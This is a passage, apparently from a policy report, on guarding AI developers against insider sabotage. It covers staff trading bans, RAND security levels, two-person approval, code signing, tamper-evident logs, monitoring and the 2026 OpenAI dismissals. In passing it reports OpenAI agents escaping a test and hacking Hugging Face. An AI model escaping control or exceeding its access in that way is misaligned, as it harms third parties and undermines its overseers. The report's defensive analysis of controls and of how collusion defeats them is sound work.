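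This would work reasonably well against sabotage, although the article is mainly about keeping controlled technology from foreign governments. Its middle level of scrutiny focuses on foreign ties, and checking those ties would not show whether an American engineer has bet on a delay.

### One arrangement for an AI developer

A developer worried about adverse positions could get most of the benefit by combining the SEC's trading reports with the conflict rule for officials. For example, a developer with 5,000 staff could ban all of them from betting against the company and require reports from perhaps 400 who can change a training run, alter test results or delay a release, including contractors and system administrators.

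| Holding | Rule | If the employee already has it |
|---|---|---|
| Puts, short sales and other bets on a fall in the employer's value | Ban for all staff | Close the position |
| Event contracts on the employer or its rivals | Ban for all staff | Sell, or stay away from the event until the contract ends |
| Shares in an unlisted rival | Declaration, and approval for new purchases | Keep them, but move off competing work |
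| Large holdings in a listed rival, owner or supplier, or any bet against one | Pre-clearance for the 400 | Sell, or move off affected work |
| Broad funds | No report | No action |

The ban needs to cover event contracts on rivals because a bet that a rival will release a model first can pay out if the employee's own company is late. It should also continue for a few months after someone leaves, to cover purchases like Duronio's. A developer could make some of a departing employee's shares conditional on following the ban, provided it defines a breach narrowly.

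Pre-clearance could be quick. An engineer who wanted to buy $60,000 of a chip supplier's shares would state the company, the amount and whether the trade was a bet on a rise or a fall. A compliance officer would check the restricted list and the engineer's current work, then answer within a day. The approval would lapse two days later, so the engineer could not hold it until useful news arrived. Software would later compare the approval with the broker's statement.

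If the company suddenly stops approving trades in one supplier's shares, staff may guess that it is about to sign or cancel a large order. The company can avoid this by keeping all its main suppliers on the restricted list permanently, although it would then refuse some harmless trades.

These checks could deter people even if they rarely caught anyone. The engineer in the delay example expected to gain $25,000 from a false test report. If the engineer would lose $500,000 in unvested shares when the company discovered the forbidden bet, a 5% chance of discovery would cancel the expected gain, even if nobody questioned the test.

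The 400 staff would also declare outside jobs, advisory roles and stakes in start-ups. Ding hid his outside companies from Google and would presumably have lied on such a form. But a false declaration, like a forbidden trade, would give the employer grounds to dismiss the person who made it.

Disclosure rules for job offers are harder to design. Section 208 applies as soon as an official starts negotiating for a job, but a company that required staff to report every interview would mostly teach them to hide interviews. A narrower rule could require staff to declare any accepted offer from a competitor or a foreign government, and any payment from either. The threat of losing unvested shares also deters staff much less once they have accepted another job.

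If a declaration reveals a conflict, reassignment is often the best remedy. For example, an engineer may have shares in an unlisted rival, acquired in an old job, and be unable to sell them. The company can let the engineer keep the shares and have someone else test the product that competes with the rival's. This is easy if ten people can run the test, but if only two can, it leaves one tester and nobody to check the result.

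The company should make such reassignments routine and keep the person's pay and rank unchanged. Otherwise, the reassignment could itself create the kind of grievance that leads to sabotage.

### What the arrangement would miss

A cryptocurrency wallet is the easiest way around these rules. An employee could secretly open one and use it to bet anonymously on Polymarket. In the example above, this could cut the chance of discovery from 5% to almost nothing, unless the delay prompted an investigation that traced the wallet. The company could ask staff to declare their wallets, but a dishonest employee would not declare the one used for the bet.

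A rule like FINRA's would also leave a gap for relatives, since it would cover a spouse and dependent children but generally not a brother or an adult child who controlled their own account. A company could forbid staff to bet through anyone else, and probably should, but it could rarely enforce the ban. It has no right to see a brother's trading records, and the brother may not know he is helping with a crime.

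A spoken promise leaves even less evidence. An outside trader could promise an employee a share of the profits, or a competitor could promise a job after a product failed. Section 208 covers an "arrangement" for future employment, so an official could break the law without a written contract, but investigators would still need a witness or a message to prove it. A disclosure form is unlikely to uncover such a promise. Controls that make sabotage difficult would work whether or not the employee had a hidden stake.

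### The cost in privacy and hiring

Trading statements show what people own and when they needed cash. A full clearance-style check would reveal far more, including debts and perhaps medical treatment. SEAD 4 bars officials from drawing a negative conclusion from mental health counselling alone. A developer should adopt at least that protection, because staff under strain might otherwise avoid getting help.

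Collecting this information also creates a danger. In Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, the security consultant Randy Watt warns that hostile outsiders may look for personal secrets they can use to blackmail staff. A list of employees with large debts would be very useful to them. A developer could reduce the risk by having an outside compliance firm hold the records and report only breaches and conflicts. It should also delete records it no longer needs.

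State law may complicate deeper background checks. According to Just Security, a California employer that orders certain background reports from an outside firm must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. A witness told the US Senate that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would not want to show a suspected agent what it had found. But they also let an innocent candidate correct a mistake, which is a good reason to be wary of removing them.

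Vetting that treated foreign relatives as grounds for suspicion could have a large effect on hiring, because many AI researchers would face delays or go elsewhere. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict vetting could slow research and deter talented people. A developer could let new staff start on less sensitive work while it completed the checks, but some researchers would not accept a job on those terms. A ban on bets against the employer would probably deter far fewer people, since most have no wish to make them.

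### What developers have adopted

Apart from OpenAI's policy on prediction markets and Anthropic's rules for selling shares, there is little public evidence of developers' rules on staff financial interests. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported in 2025 that Anthropic would introduce "multiple clearance levels", permissions for each role and training on insider risk. The clearance levels concern which data staff can see, and the article does not mention checks on their finances.

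Mint reports that OpenAI has warned staff that outsiders might offer them money for information, and that Anthropic and Google staff have received similar warnings. Such warnings may help an honest employee recognise an improper offer early. They would be more useful if staff could report the offer without fearing that the company would suspect them.

Competition may discourage stricter vetting. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* quotes Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". That objection has some force against a background check that delays a new researcher for months, but much less against a trading ban, which takes almost none of a researcher's time.

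## Access controls against trusted employees: the RAND security levels and company practice

A developer cannot find out about every wallet, spoken promise or relative who holds assets for an employee, so it also has to limit the damage that staff can do, whatever they own. Most public discussion of how to do this uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, which describes how well a developer can prevent the theft of a model. Some of the same measures would also stop an employee from damaging a model, but a few could make sabotage easier.

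### The five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed to stop that group. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also has the protections in SL1 and SL2.

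| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Least privilege, access logs, backups, limits on sharing accounts |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a log of every sensitive action, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive actions, fewer people with access to weights, an insider threat programme |
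| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Logs protected by hardware, occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters the data centre |

RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose the weights. It judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set detailed requirements for that level.

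RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. RAND left them out of SL2 but warned that they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. It grouped disgruntled employees with criminal hackers because the two cost about the same to defend against, although the measures only partly overlap. A company could therefore have most of the SL3 measures in place, including all those against outsiders, and still be poorly protected against its own staff.

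SL3 covers an engineer acting alone to win a bet. If a foreign government has bribed or blackmailed the engineer, stopping them might take SL4 or SL5, because they would have that government's help.

Some developers may not have reached SL2. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers at AI developers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. She expected developers to confine weights to data centres over time.

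### Where theft and sabotage differ

RAND limited its report to theft, copying and imitation of the weights. It said protecting a model from tampering or loss was also important but did not cover it, and its list of attacks excludes poisoned training data.

Some protections against theft do almost nothing against sabotage. For example, if a company caps the rate at which data can leave the building at one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. The cap would not stop someone from deleting the model, because deletion sends no data out of the building. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it, has a similar limit. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities. It can hide the weights from an administrator, but a training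 job sabotaged with a bad setting would still run normally inside it.

At SL3, staff run the model through software that gives them no direct access to the weight file. This protects against theft, and also against sabotage if the software prevents staff from overwriting the file.

Sabotage may be easier to control than leaks. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to the know-how behind a model, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. A saboteur, by contrast, usually has to change a file, a setting or a test record, and the company can control the system that holds it. The main exception is an employee who causes a delay by working slowly or raising a false alarm.

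### Fewer people with the power to do damage

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their task requires. To prevent sabotage, the tightest limits belong on permissions to change or delete files and to stop other people's jobs. A company can let many people read its training code but very few change the copy used for an important run.

Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to perhaps the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. If each person with access had a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of attempting sabotage in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 10% a year with 1,000 people and 0.3% with 30. At any similarly low rate, the risk is nearly proportional to the number of people.

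A company can also make access temporary. Anthropic's public history of its safety policy (2026) includes security plans from October 2024, which the company described as non-binding. Under those plans, nobody would have permanent high-level access to model weights. Staff would request temporary access, give a reason, confirm the request on a physical security device and get another employee's approval. A saboteur with a genuine task could still get access, but would leave a dated request with a stated reason.

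Least privilege often fails gradually. People keep old permissions when they change projects, managers grant exceptions in emergencies and never withdraw them, and some administrators need wide access to do their jobs. The engineer Wang deleted his Beijing employer's files with a login that should have stopped working weeks earlier.

Access controls slow research mainly by making researchers wait for approval. If 500 researchers each make two requests a month and wait two hours for each, they wait 2,000 hours a month, roughly the working time of 12 people. They can do other work while they wait, so they lose less time than this. A company can reduce the loss further by approving low-risk requests automatically.

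When someone leaves, the company should remove all their access, including service accounts, shared passwords and jobs still running in their name. If it is dismissing them, it should do this before or during the meeting. Removing access does not stop someone who has already planted code or created a secret account, as most of the saboteurs studied by Moore and colleagues had. It barely slows research, except that a person locked out immediately cannot hand over their work. One compromise is to make the person's access read-only on the day they resign and limit it to what they need for the handover.

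### Approval by a second person

The two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action, such as overwriting weights, deleting backups or changing the code of a major training run. It stops both a saboteur who acts alone and an outsider who has stolen one employee's login.

Two people can defeat an approval requirement by working together. Suppose one colleague in 1,000 would knowingly help. If the system picks the approver at random, a saboteur has a 0.1% chance of getting a willing one. If the saboteur can choose among 50 approvers, there is about a 5% chance that at least one would help, and the saboteur may know who it is. Random assignment is therefore an easy improvement. Asking someone to collude is also risky, because they may report it.

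Routine approval is probably a more common failure. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless changes stops reading them closely, and a saboteur can hide one bad line in a long change submitted just before a deadline. The company can measure this by planting harmless imitations of sabotage and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 14 out of 20, the best estimate of their success rate is 70%, but the true rate could easily be between 50% and 90%. The company should tell reviewers that it runs such tests and must remove the planted changes before they reach a real run.

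The rule can also make bets on a delay more dangerous, because each extra approver could profit by refusing. A company can avoid this by requiring approval from any k members of a larger group of n. It then takes k dishonest or careless members to pass a harmful action, and n − k + 1 refusals to block a good one.

| Approvals required | Members needed to pass a harmful action | Members needed to block a good one |
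|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Any 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

Requiring approval from any two of five members makes obstruction hard, but a saboteur who can choose whom to ask will go to the two most careless. Requiring three is a better balance, though it takes more people's time. Under either rule, a majority should not be able to ignore a reported fault. If one tester reports a strange result, as the engineer in the delay example did falsely, someone else should repeat the test. Repeating it still takes time, but the person who has bet on a delay no longer controls how long the delay lasts.

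Requiring a second person for every action would slow research badly. A developer can limit the delay by applying the rule only to actions that are hard to reverse or that affect other people's work. Researchers can then still act alone on their own experiments, even if they risk breaking them.

### Dividing the work and signing it

Separation of duties assigns tasks that check each other to different people. The engineer who trains a model cannot edit its test results, for example, and the administrator of the training machines cannot delete the backups. An engineer who sabotaged a model would then go unnoticed only if independent testers missed the drop in quality.

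Employees who collude can also defeat this separation, as can a senior administrator who controls both systems. Separation is particularly hard for small teams, because the person who wrote a test may be the only one who understands it. It also slows ordinary repairs, because a researcher who finds a mistake in someone else's test has to ask for a correction instead of making it.

Signatures prevent code from running if its author alters it after a colleague approves it. Software computes a fingerprint of the approved file, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. The approver signs the fingerprint with a secret digital key. The training machines compute the fingerprint again before they run the file, and run it only if the result matches the signed fingerprint. Anthropic's 2024 plans included related measures, such as requiring a record of where each software package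 came from. At SL3, RAND recommends frequently comparing a system's configuration with a trusted copy.

A signature proves that a file is the one the approver saw, but the approver may have missed something harmful in it. Anyone who steals the signing key can sign any file. Signing code also doesn't protect against altered training data, so a developer needs to sign its datasets as well.

Signing takes little time for a finished program but would be a nuisance for code that a researcher edits every few minutes. Small experiments can use unsigned code if they run on machines that cannot alter the files of a major run.

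### Detecting and undoing damage

A tamper-evident log makes changes to its entries detectable. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone alters entry 500, the fingerprints after it stop matching. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute all of them. To expose this, the system can send the latest fingerprint every few minutes to a machine that someone else controls. The administrator could then rewrite only entries from the last few minutes without leaving evidence.

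Such a log raises the chance of catching a saboteur, though it does not prevent the damage. In the expected-gain example, being caught would cost the employee $2 million. If a better log raised the chance of detection from 1% to 10%, the expected cost of punishment would rise by $180,000, enough to outweigh most of the gains calculated so far. This deters only employees who know about the log. Someone who uses a colleague's unlocked computer can still cause the log to identify the wrong person. Logging takes almost none of researchers' time, but the company has to pay someone to read the results.

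Recoverable copies of a model limit the loss from sabotage. Suppose a training run costs $1 million a day and the system saves a copy of the model every six hours. Deleting the current version then destroys at most $250,000 of work. But if someone alters the training code and engineers don't notice for 20 days, they lose $20 million of work, and can recover the earlier work only if they still have a copy from before the change. A developer should therefore keep some copies for as long as damage might stay hidden.

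Keeping backups of the weights protects against sabotage but makes theft easier, because every extra copy is another one to steal. RAND advises companies to restrict and monitor copies of the weights, but if a company kept only one, a saboteur would have to destroy only that copy. A developer can guard against both theft and sabotage by encrypting its backups and giving the keys to people who cannot access the storage. It can also use storage that prevents anyone from deleting a file before a fixed date.

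Backups do little against a bet on a short delay, because restoring a model and checking it may take several days.

### What developers promise about insiders

Anthropic has published the clearest statement about which insiders its security is meant to stop. In May 2025 it introduced protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the security measures aim to prevent people from illicitly obtaining model weights, so they share RAND's focus on theft.

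In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had, or could obtain, access to systems that process model weights, while a basic insider had no such access. An ordinary engineer on a training team could therefore count as sophisticated without any skill in spying.

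The exclusion thus covered many of the people best placed to sabotage a model. Anthropic may still have had controls on them, but it did not claim that its standard would stop them.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but did not change its position on insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote the first risk report under the new policy, in which Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for ASL-3. Anthropic said that stopping them would require more investment in security than it had yet made.

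Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that, by the time AI can do most of the work of AI research, every leading developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe. This would require restrictions on everyone up to the chief executive, and would have to account for the possibility of unauthorised changes to models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendation alone. Its plan for that stage includes using AI to search records of its development work for worrying behaviour by staff.

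The February statement may now be out of date. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's next risk report, says that progress in AI hacking led to changes in several parts of that report, including the appendix on weight security.

The policy also bars outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, which should rule out a bet against it as well as a shareholding. A false review could delay a release or frighten investors, so the rule removes one possible motive for sabotage by non-employees.

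OpenAI describes its aim more broadly. Its Preparedness Framework, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, says that safeguards should withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)", which covers insiders and appears to exclude none of them. But it does not specify how much access or skill an insider would need to defeat the safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is better protected than Anthropic or has been less specific.

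Google DeepMind's position on human insiders is harder to establish. The passage Delaney and colleagues cite from its Frontier Safety Framework is about AI models that might undermine human control inside the company. Controls on what a model may do to Google's systems could also restrict an employee who instructs the model, but they are not a commitment about staff.

### Broad access to code at OpenAI

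In a November 2026 Reuters article carried by NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI said that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone who could open it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff had raised security concerns since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The repository's size and complexity may once have given some protection, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

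OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the main repository contains only part of its code, and does not contain model weights or critical details of its models. It also said that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states.

Both accounts can be true, since many staff could have had wide access to ordinary code while a few controlled the most valuable files. The complaint also concerns what people could read, so it is more relevant to theft than to sabotage, although read access would help a saboteur learn how the company's systems are laid out.

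The article's account of OpenAI's internal tools is more relevant to sabotage. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of these tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Staff often modified the tools, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. In such a system, a harmful change might be mistaken for one made for convenience. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

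Weak limits on staff access also help outsiders who take over an employee's account. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including the main code repository. Least privilege would have limited what the researchers could open through those accounts.

OpenAI has since put more people on the problem. One source said that in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure. If so, the company accepted a large short-term setback to its other engineering work.

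### Recruits from intelligence agencies

Developers have also hired people with experience of catching spies. According to a Financial Times report from 24 November, summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

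Some of the new measures are physical. OpenAI has put turnstiles and screened-off areas in its offices, and Meta keeps its most advanced AI team in a building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers make it harder to hide a recorder in a meeting room, but they protect much less against sabotage, because an engineer with the right permissions can usually damage a training run from an ordinary desk.

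Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit and blackmail people, and should be good at noticing when it happens. They are less likely to spot an employee who has bet on a late release. Finding that person depends more on engineers who can recognize normal changes to a training run, and on a compliance team that enforces trading rules.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This covers an engineer who corrupts a model before its release. It probably also covers one who deletes the weights, though "modification" describes deletion less well.

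The clause does not apply to much of an AI developer's work. Without touching the weights, an employee could sabotage a model by poisoning its training data or falsifying a safety test. A developer could still cover such acts in its framework, and the law separately requires the developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using models internally.

SB 53 also sets no minimum standard of protection, though a company must describe its practices and follow its own plan, according to Delaney and colleagues. A developer could therefore admit that it cannot stop an employee with access to the weights and still comply. It would face more legal risk if it promised a two-person rule and then let staff skip it. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy is not a complete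 account of its legal commitments.

According to Delaney and colleagues, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. Developers would probably not have to report sabotage that ruined a training run and cost only money, so the public might never learn of it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on insiders. Appendix 4.4 commits signatories to "protect against insider threats", with no exception for sophisticated ones. It explicitly mentions sabotage only by AI models, but "insider threat" ordinarily refers to human employees. Signatories must describe all their security measures to the European AI Office, which could ask how a company that excludes some insiders from its own standard meets the commitment. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must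 show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators how many employees and contractors have each type of access, including access to weights. They suggest reporting this in a confidential annex, because a public description of the controls could help an insider evade them. A regulator could use the figures to check whether 30 or 1,000 people can alter the most important model at a company that promises least privilege.

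## Monitoring staff and protecting dissent: the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

Even strict access controls leave some people able to damage a training run, so developers also monitor their staff. Monitoring may catch a saboteur, but it also picks up people who are unhappy, secretive or critical for legitimate reasons. It can be hard to tell disloyalty from dissent, as a case at OpenAI shows. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. They deny mishandling confidential information and say they were pressing the company on safety. Nobody has publicly accused them of sabotage or of holding an adverse position.

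### What an insider-risk programme watches

An insider-risk programme collects signs that a staff member might harm the organisation, and a team interprets them. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020) divides the work into detecting, assessing and managing possible threats. Its approach combines software with reports from colleagues and managers, who may notice a grievance or threat that no computer has recorded.

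| Source | What might raise an alert | A common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | An administrator opens the training machines at 3 a.m. | A run failed overnight |
| Downloads | An engineer copies far more files than usual | The engineer has changed projects |
| Code changes | Someone edits a test that another team maintains | The usual maintainer is on holiday |
| Personnel events | An employee resigns or misses a promotion | Most disappointed people do no harm |
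| Reports by colleagues | A teammate describes a threat | The two have quarrelled, or one misheard a joke |

Monitoring software often compares each person's activity with their own past behaviour and with that of people in similar jobs. In its job advertisement *Insider Risk Investigator*, OpenAI asked for experience with tools that collect system logs and analyse users' behaviour. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* describes a job writing and tuning the rules that trigger alerts, and supporting investigations with the legal and personnel departments.

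Suppose an alert shows that an engineer deleted several saved copies of a model at 11 p.m. An analyst checks whether the engineer was on call and whether a colleague had approved the deletion. If it was a routine clean-up, the inquiry ends within minutes. If nothing explains it, the analyst preserves the logs and passes the case to a small team. CISA recommends drawing this team from several departments, including security, personnel and legal. The team can examine the engineer's other recent changes, speak to the manager, suspend access and eventually question the engineer. CISA's guide also lists offering help as a possible response, because an employee whose behavior worries colleagues may be in trouble and have no plan to hurt anyone.

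Records of code changes and deletions are the most useful for detecting sabotage, while download alerts mainly catch theft. None of these sources would normally reveal an event contract that an engineer bought on a private phone, so workplace monitoring has to detect the damage or the preparations for it.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a developer has 5,300 staff, about as many as Anthropic, and 0.1% of them are hostile. Its monitoring programme flags 80% of the hostile staff and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. All three rates are invented.

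About five people are hostile, and the programme flags four of them. It wrongly flags just 1% of the other 5,295 or so, but that is 53 people, so only about 7% of those it flags are hostile.

If the monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of staff each month, independently of previous months, about 600 innocent people would come under suspicion at least once in a year. If a company treated every flag as an accusation, many staff would soon resent it.

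A second check makes the flags much more reliable. Suppose analysts look for a work reason behind each flag, and this clears 90% of the innocent people but also 10% of the hostile ones. About four hostile people and five innocent ones remain flagged. The share of correct flags has risen to 42%, which justifies a closer look but does not justify dismissing all nine.

Monitoring only the 400 people who could alter a training run, falsify a test or delay a release would cut the first round of false flags from 53 to four, so far fewer innocent people would have to explain themselves. Each flag would be no more reliable, though, unless hostility were more common among the 400 or the alerts worked better on them.

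### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the leak inquiry that followed. Security staff called in several employees, including Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear.

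About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

Korbak and Balesni had work reasons to talk to outsiders. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was its main technical contact there. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss this with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

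The three describe different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says the company told him orally that he had used unsanctioned channels to communicate with a third party. Balesni says he heard that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had received this access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, and that when she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information, as does Greenblatt.

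OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond the matters in the letter. Its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but has not published details. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access itself, so the case against her is particularly unclear.

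The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have messages that it cannot publish without exposing secrets or other people's private affairs. The researchers' account is more specific, but they have an obvious interest in being believed, and nobody can now read the messages that disappeared. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi was sceptical of the company but accepted that the explanation for the dismissals could be anything from a pretext to a serious offence. Even if OpenAI is right, the conduct it has described is mishandling of information.

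The disappearing messages are fairly weak evidence of hostility. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If hostile employees were twice as likely as innocent ones to use it, finding it on the phone of someone the programme in the invented example had flagged would raise the chance that the person was hostile from 7% to about 14%.

### Staff warnings that went unheeded

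Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could ship on time. The employees said no new security measures followed, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next.

Two employees also told the newspaper that the company had brushed aside other concerns about testing or acted on them too slowly. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took such reports seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster".

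The newspaper saw the emails, so the exchange is well supported. It is harder to know whether acting on the warning would have prevented the attack. A company of that size receives many warnings that come to nothing, and people forget those. But the executives' reported reply was about the schedule and did not dispute the risk.

OpenAI had earlier dismissed another researcher who warned it about security. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo warning that China could infiltrate the company, and he shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked OpenAI, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reported that the company dismissed a second researcher,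 Pavel Izmailov, at the same time, and that it had been advertising for an insider-risk investigator since at least mid-January.

These cases could be retaliation. People who care enough about safety to challenge executives may also be more likely to consult outsiders, and so to break confidentiality rules. Both explanations could be true of the same person. The second is more likely when an employer ignores internal warnings, because frustrated staff will look for someone else who will listen.

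In October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that they also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published its answers. California's attorney general has separately sued the company over its safeguards. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

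### Why a critic can look like a saboteur

In the CERT sabotage model, which was built from past cases, open disgruntlement is a warning sign, but safety researchers may express it as part of their job. Before his dismissal, Korbak had written publicly, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Software that searched for angry messages would probably flag him but miss a cheerful engineer who had bet $12,500 on a late release.

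A critic usually wants managers to know about the complaint, while a saboteur hides the damage. An employee who refuses to approve a model and explains why gives others a claim they can test, which an employee who secretly changes a test result does not. Investigators should therefore pay more attention to unexplained changes in systems than to opinions, even harsh ones.

A ban on bets against the company also helps honest critics, because an employee who can show that they have made no such bets is harder to discredit as a profiteer.

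Fear among staff also makes sabotage harder to detect. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If a tester notices that someone has altered a result but keeps quiet for fear of seeming disloyal, the company loses a warning it could not get from its logs.

### Resentment and support

Intrusive monitoring may provoke some of the misconduct it is meant to prevent. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers and found that electronic monitoring had almost no relationship with performance, but monitored workers reported slightly more stress and counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules. The correlation with counterproductive behaviour was 0.09, so monitoring accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Some employers may also have introduced monitoring because their staff were already misbehaving.

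An experiment by Thiel, Bonner and colleagues avoids that last problem. They gave 200 US workers a chance to cheat on a task and told half that they were under electronic surveillance. Those workers cheated more. The researchers concluded that monitoring made people feel less responsible for their conduct, and that the effect was weaker when people thought they were treated fairly. Cheating on a small task is very different from corrupting a training run, but the result is a reason to explain monitoring to staff and keep it narrow.

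Researchers at CERT have studied the alternative, which they call positive incentives. For *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues analysed a few past incidents and surveyed a small group of organisations that dealt with insider threats. They looked at whether staff felt engaged in their work, connected to their colleagues and supported by their employer. Organisations whose staff seemed to feel better supported had fewer insider incidents, and support appeared to matter more than engagement or connection.

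The researchers called their work exploratory, and it cannot show that support prevents sabotage. A well-run company may have both kinder managers and better access controls, and a serious incident could make staff feel less supported. The practices they recommend are at least inexpensive: fair treatment, recognition for good work, honest communication, and help with personal or professional problems.

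Older experimental evidence supports this. Greenberg (1990) studied three plants run by one employer, which cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of them. Managers explained the cut fully and with evident regret at one plant, but gave a short, impersonal explanation at the other. Theft rose at both, but much more where the explanation was poor. It barely changed at the third plant, where pay wasn't cut. This was petty theft by a few hundred workers at most, but their situation resembles that of Duronio, who was angered by a smaller bonus at UBS. Explaining a disappointing share grant carefully takes an AI developer very little effort.

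### OpenAI's exit agreements

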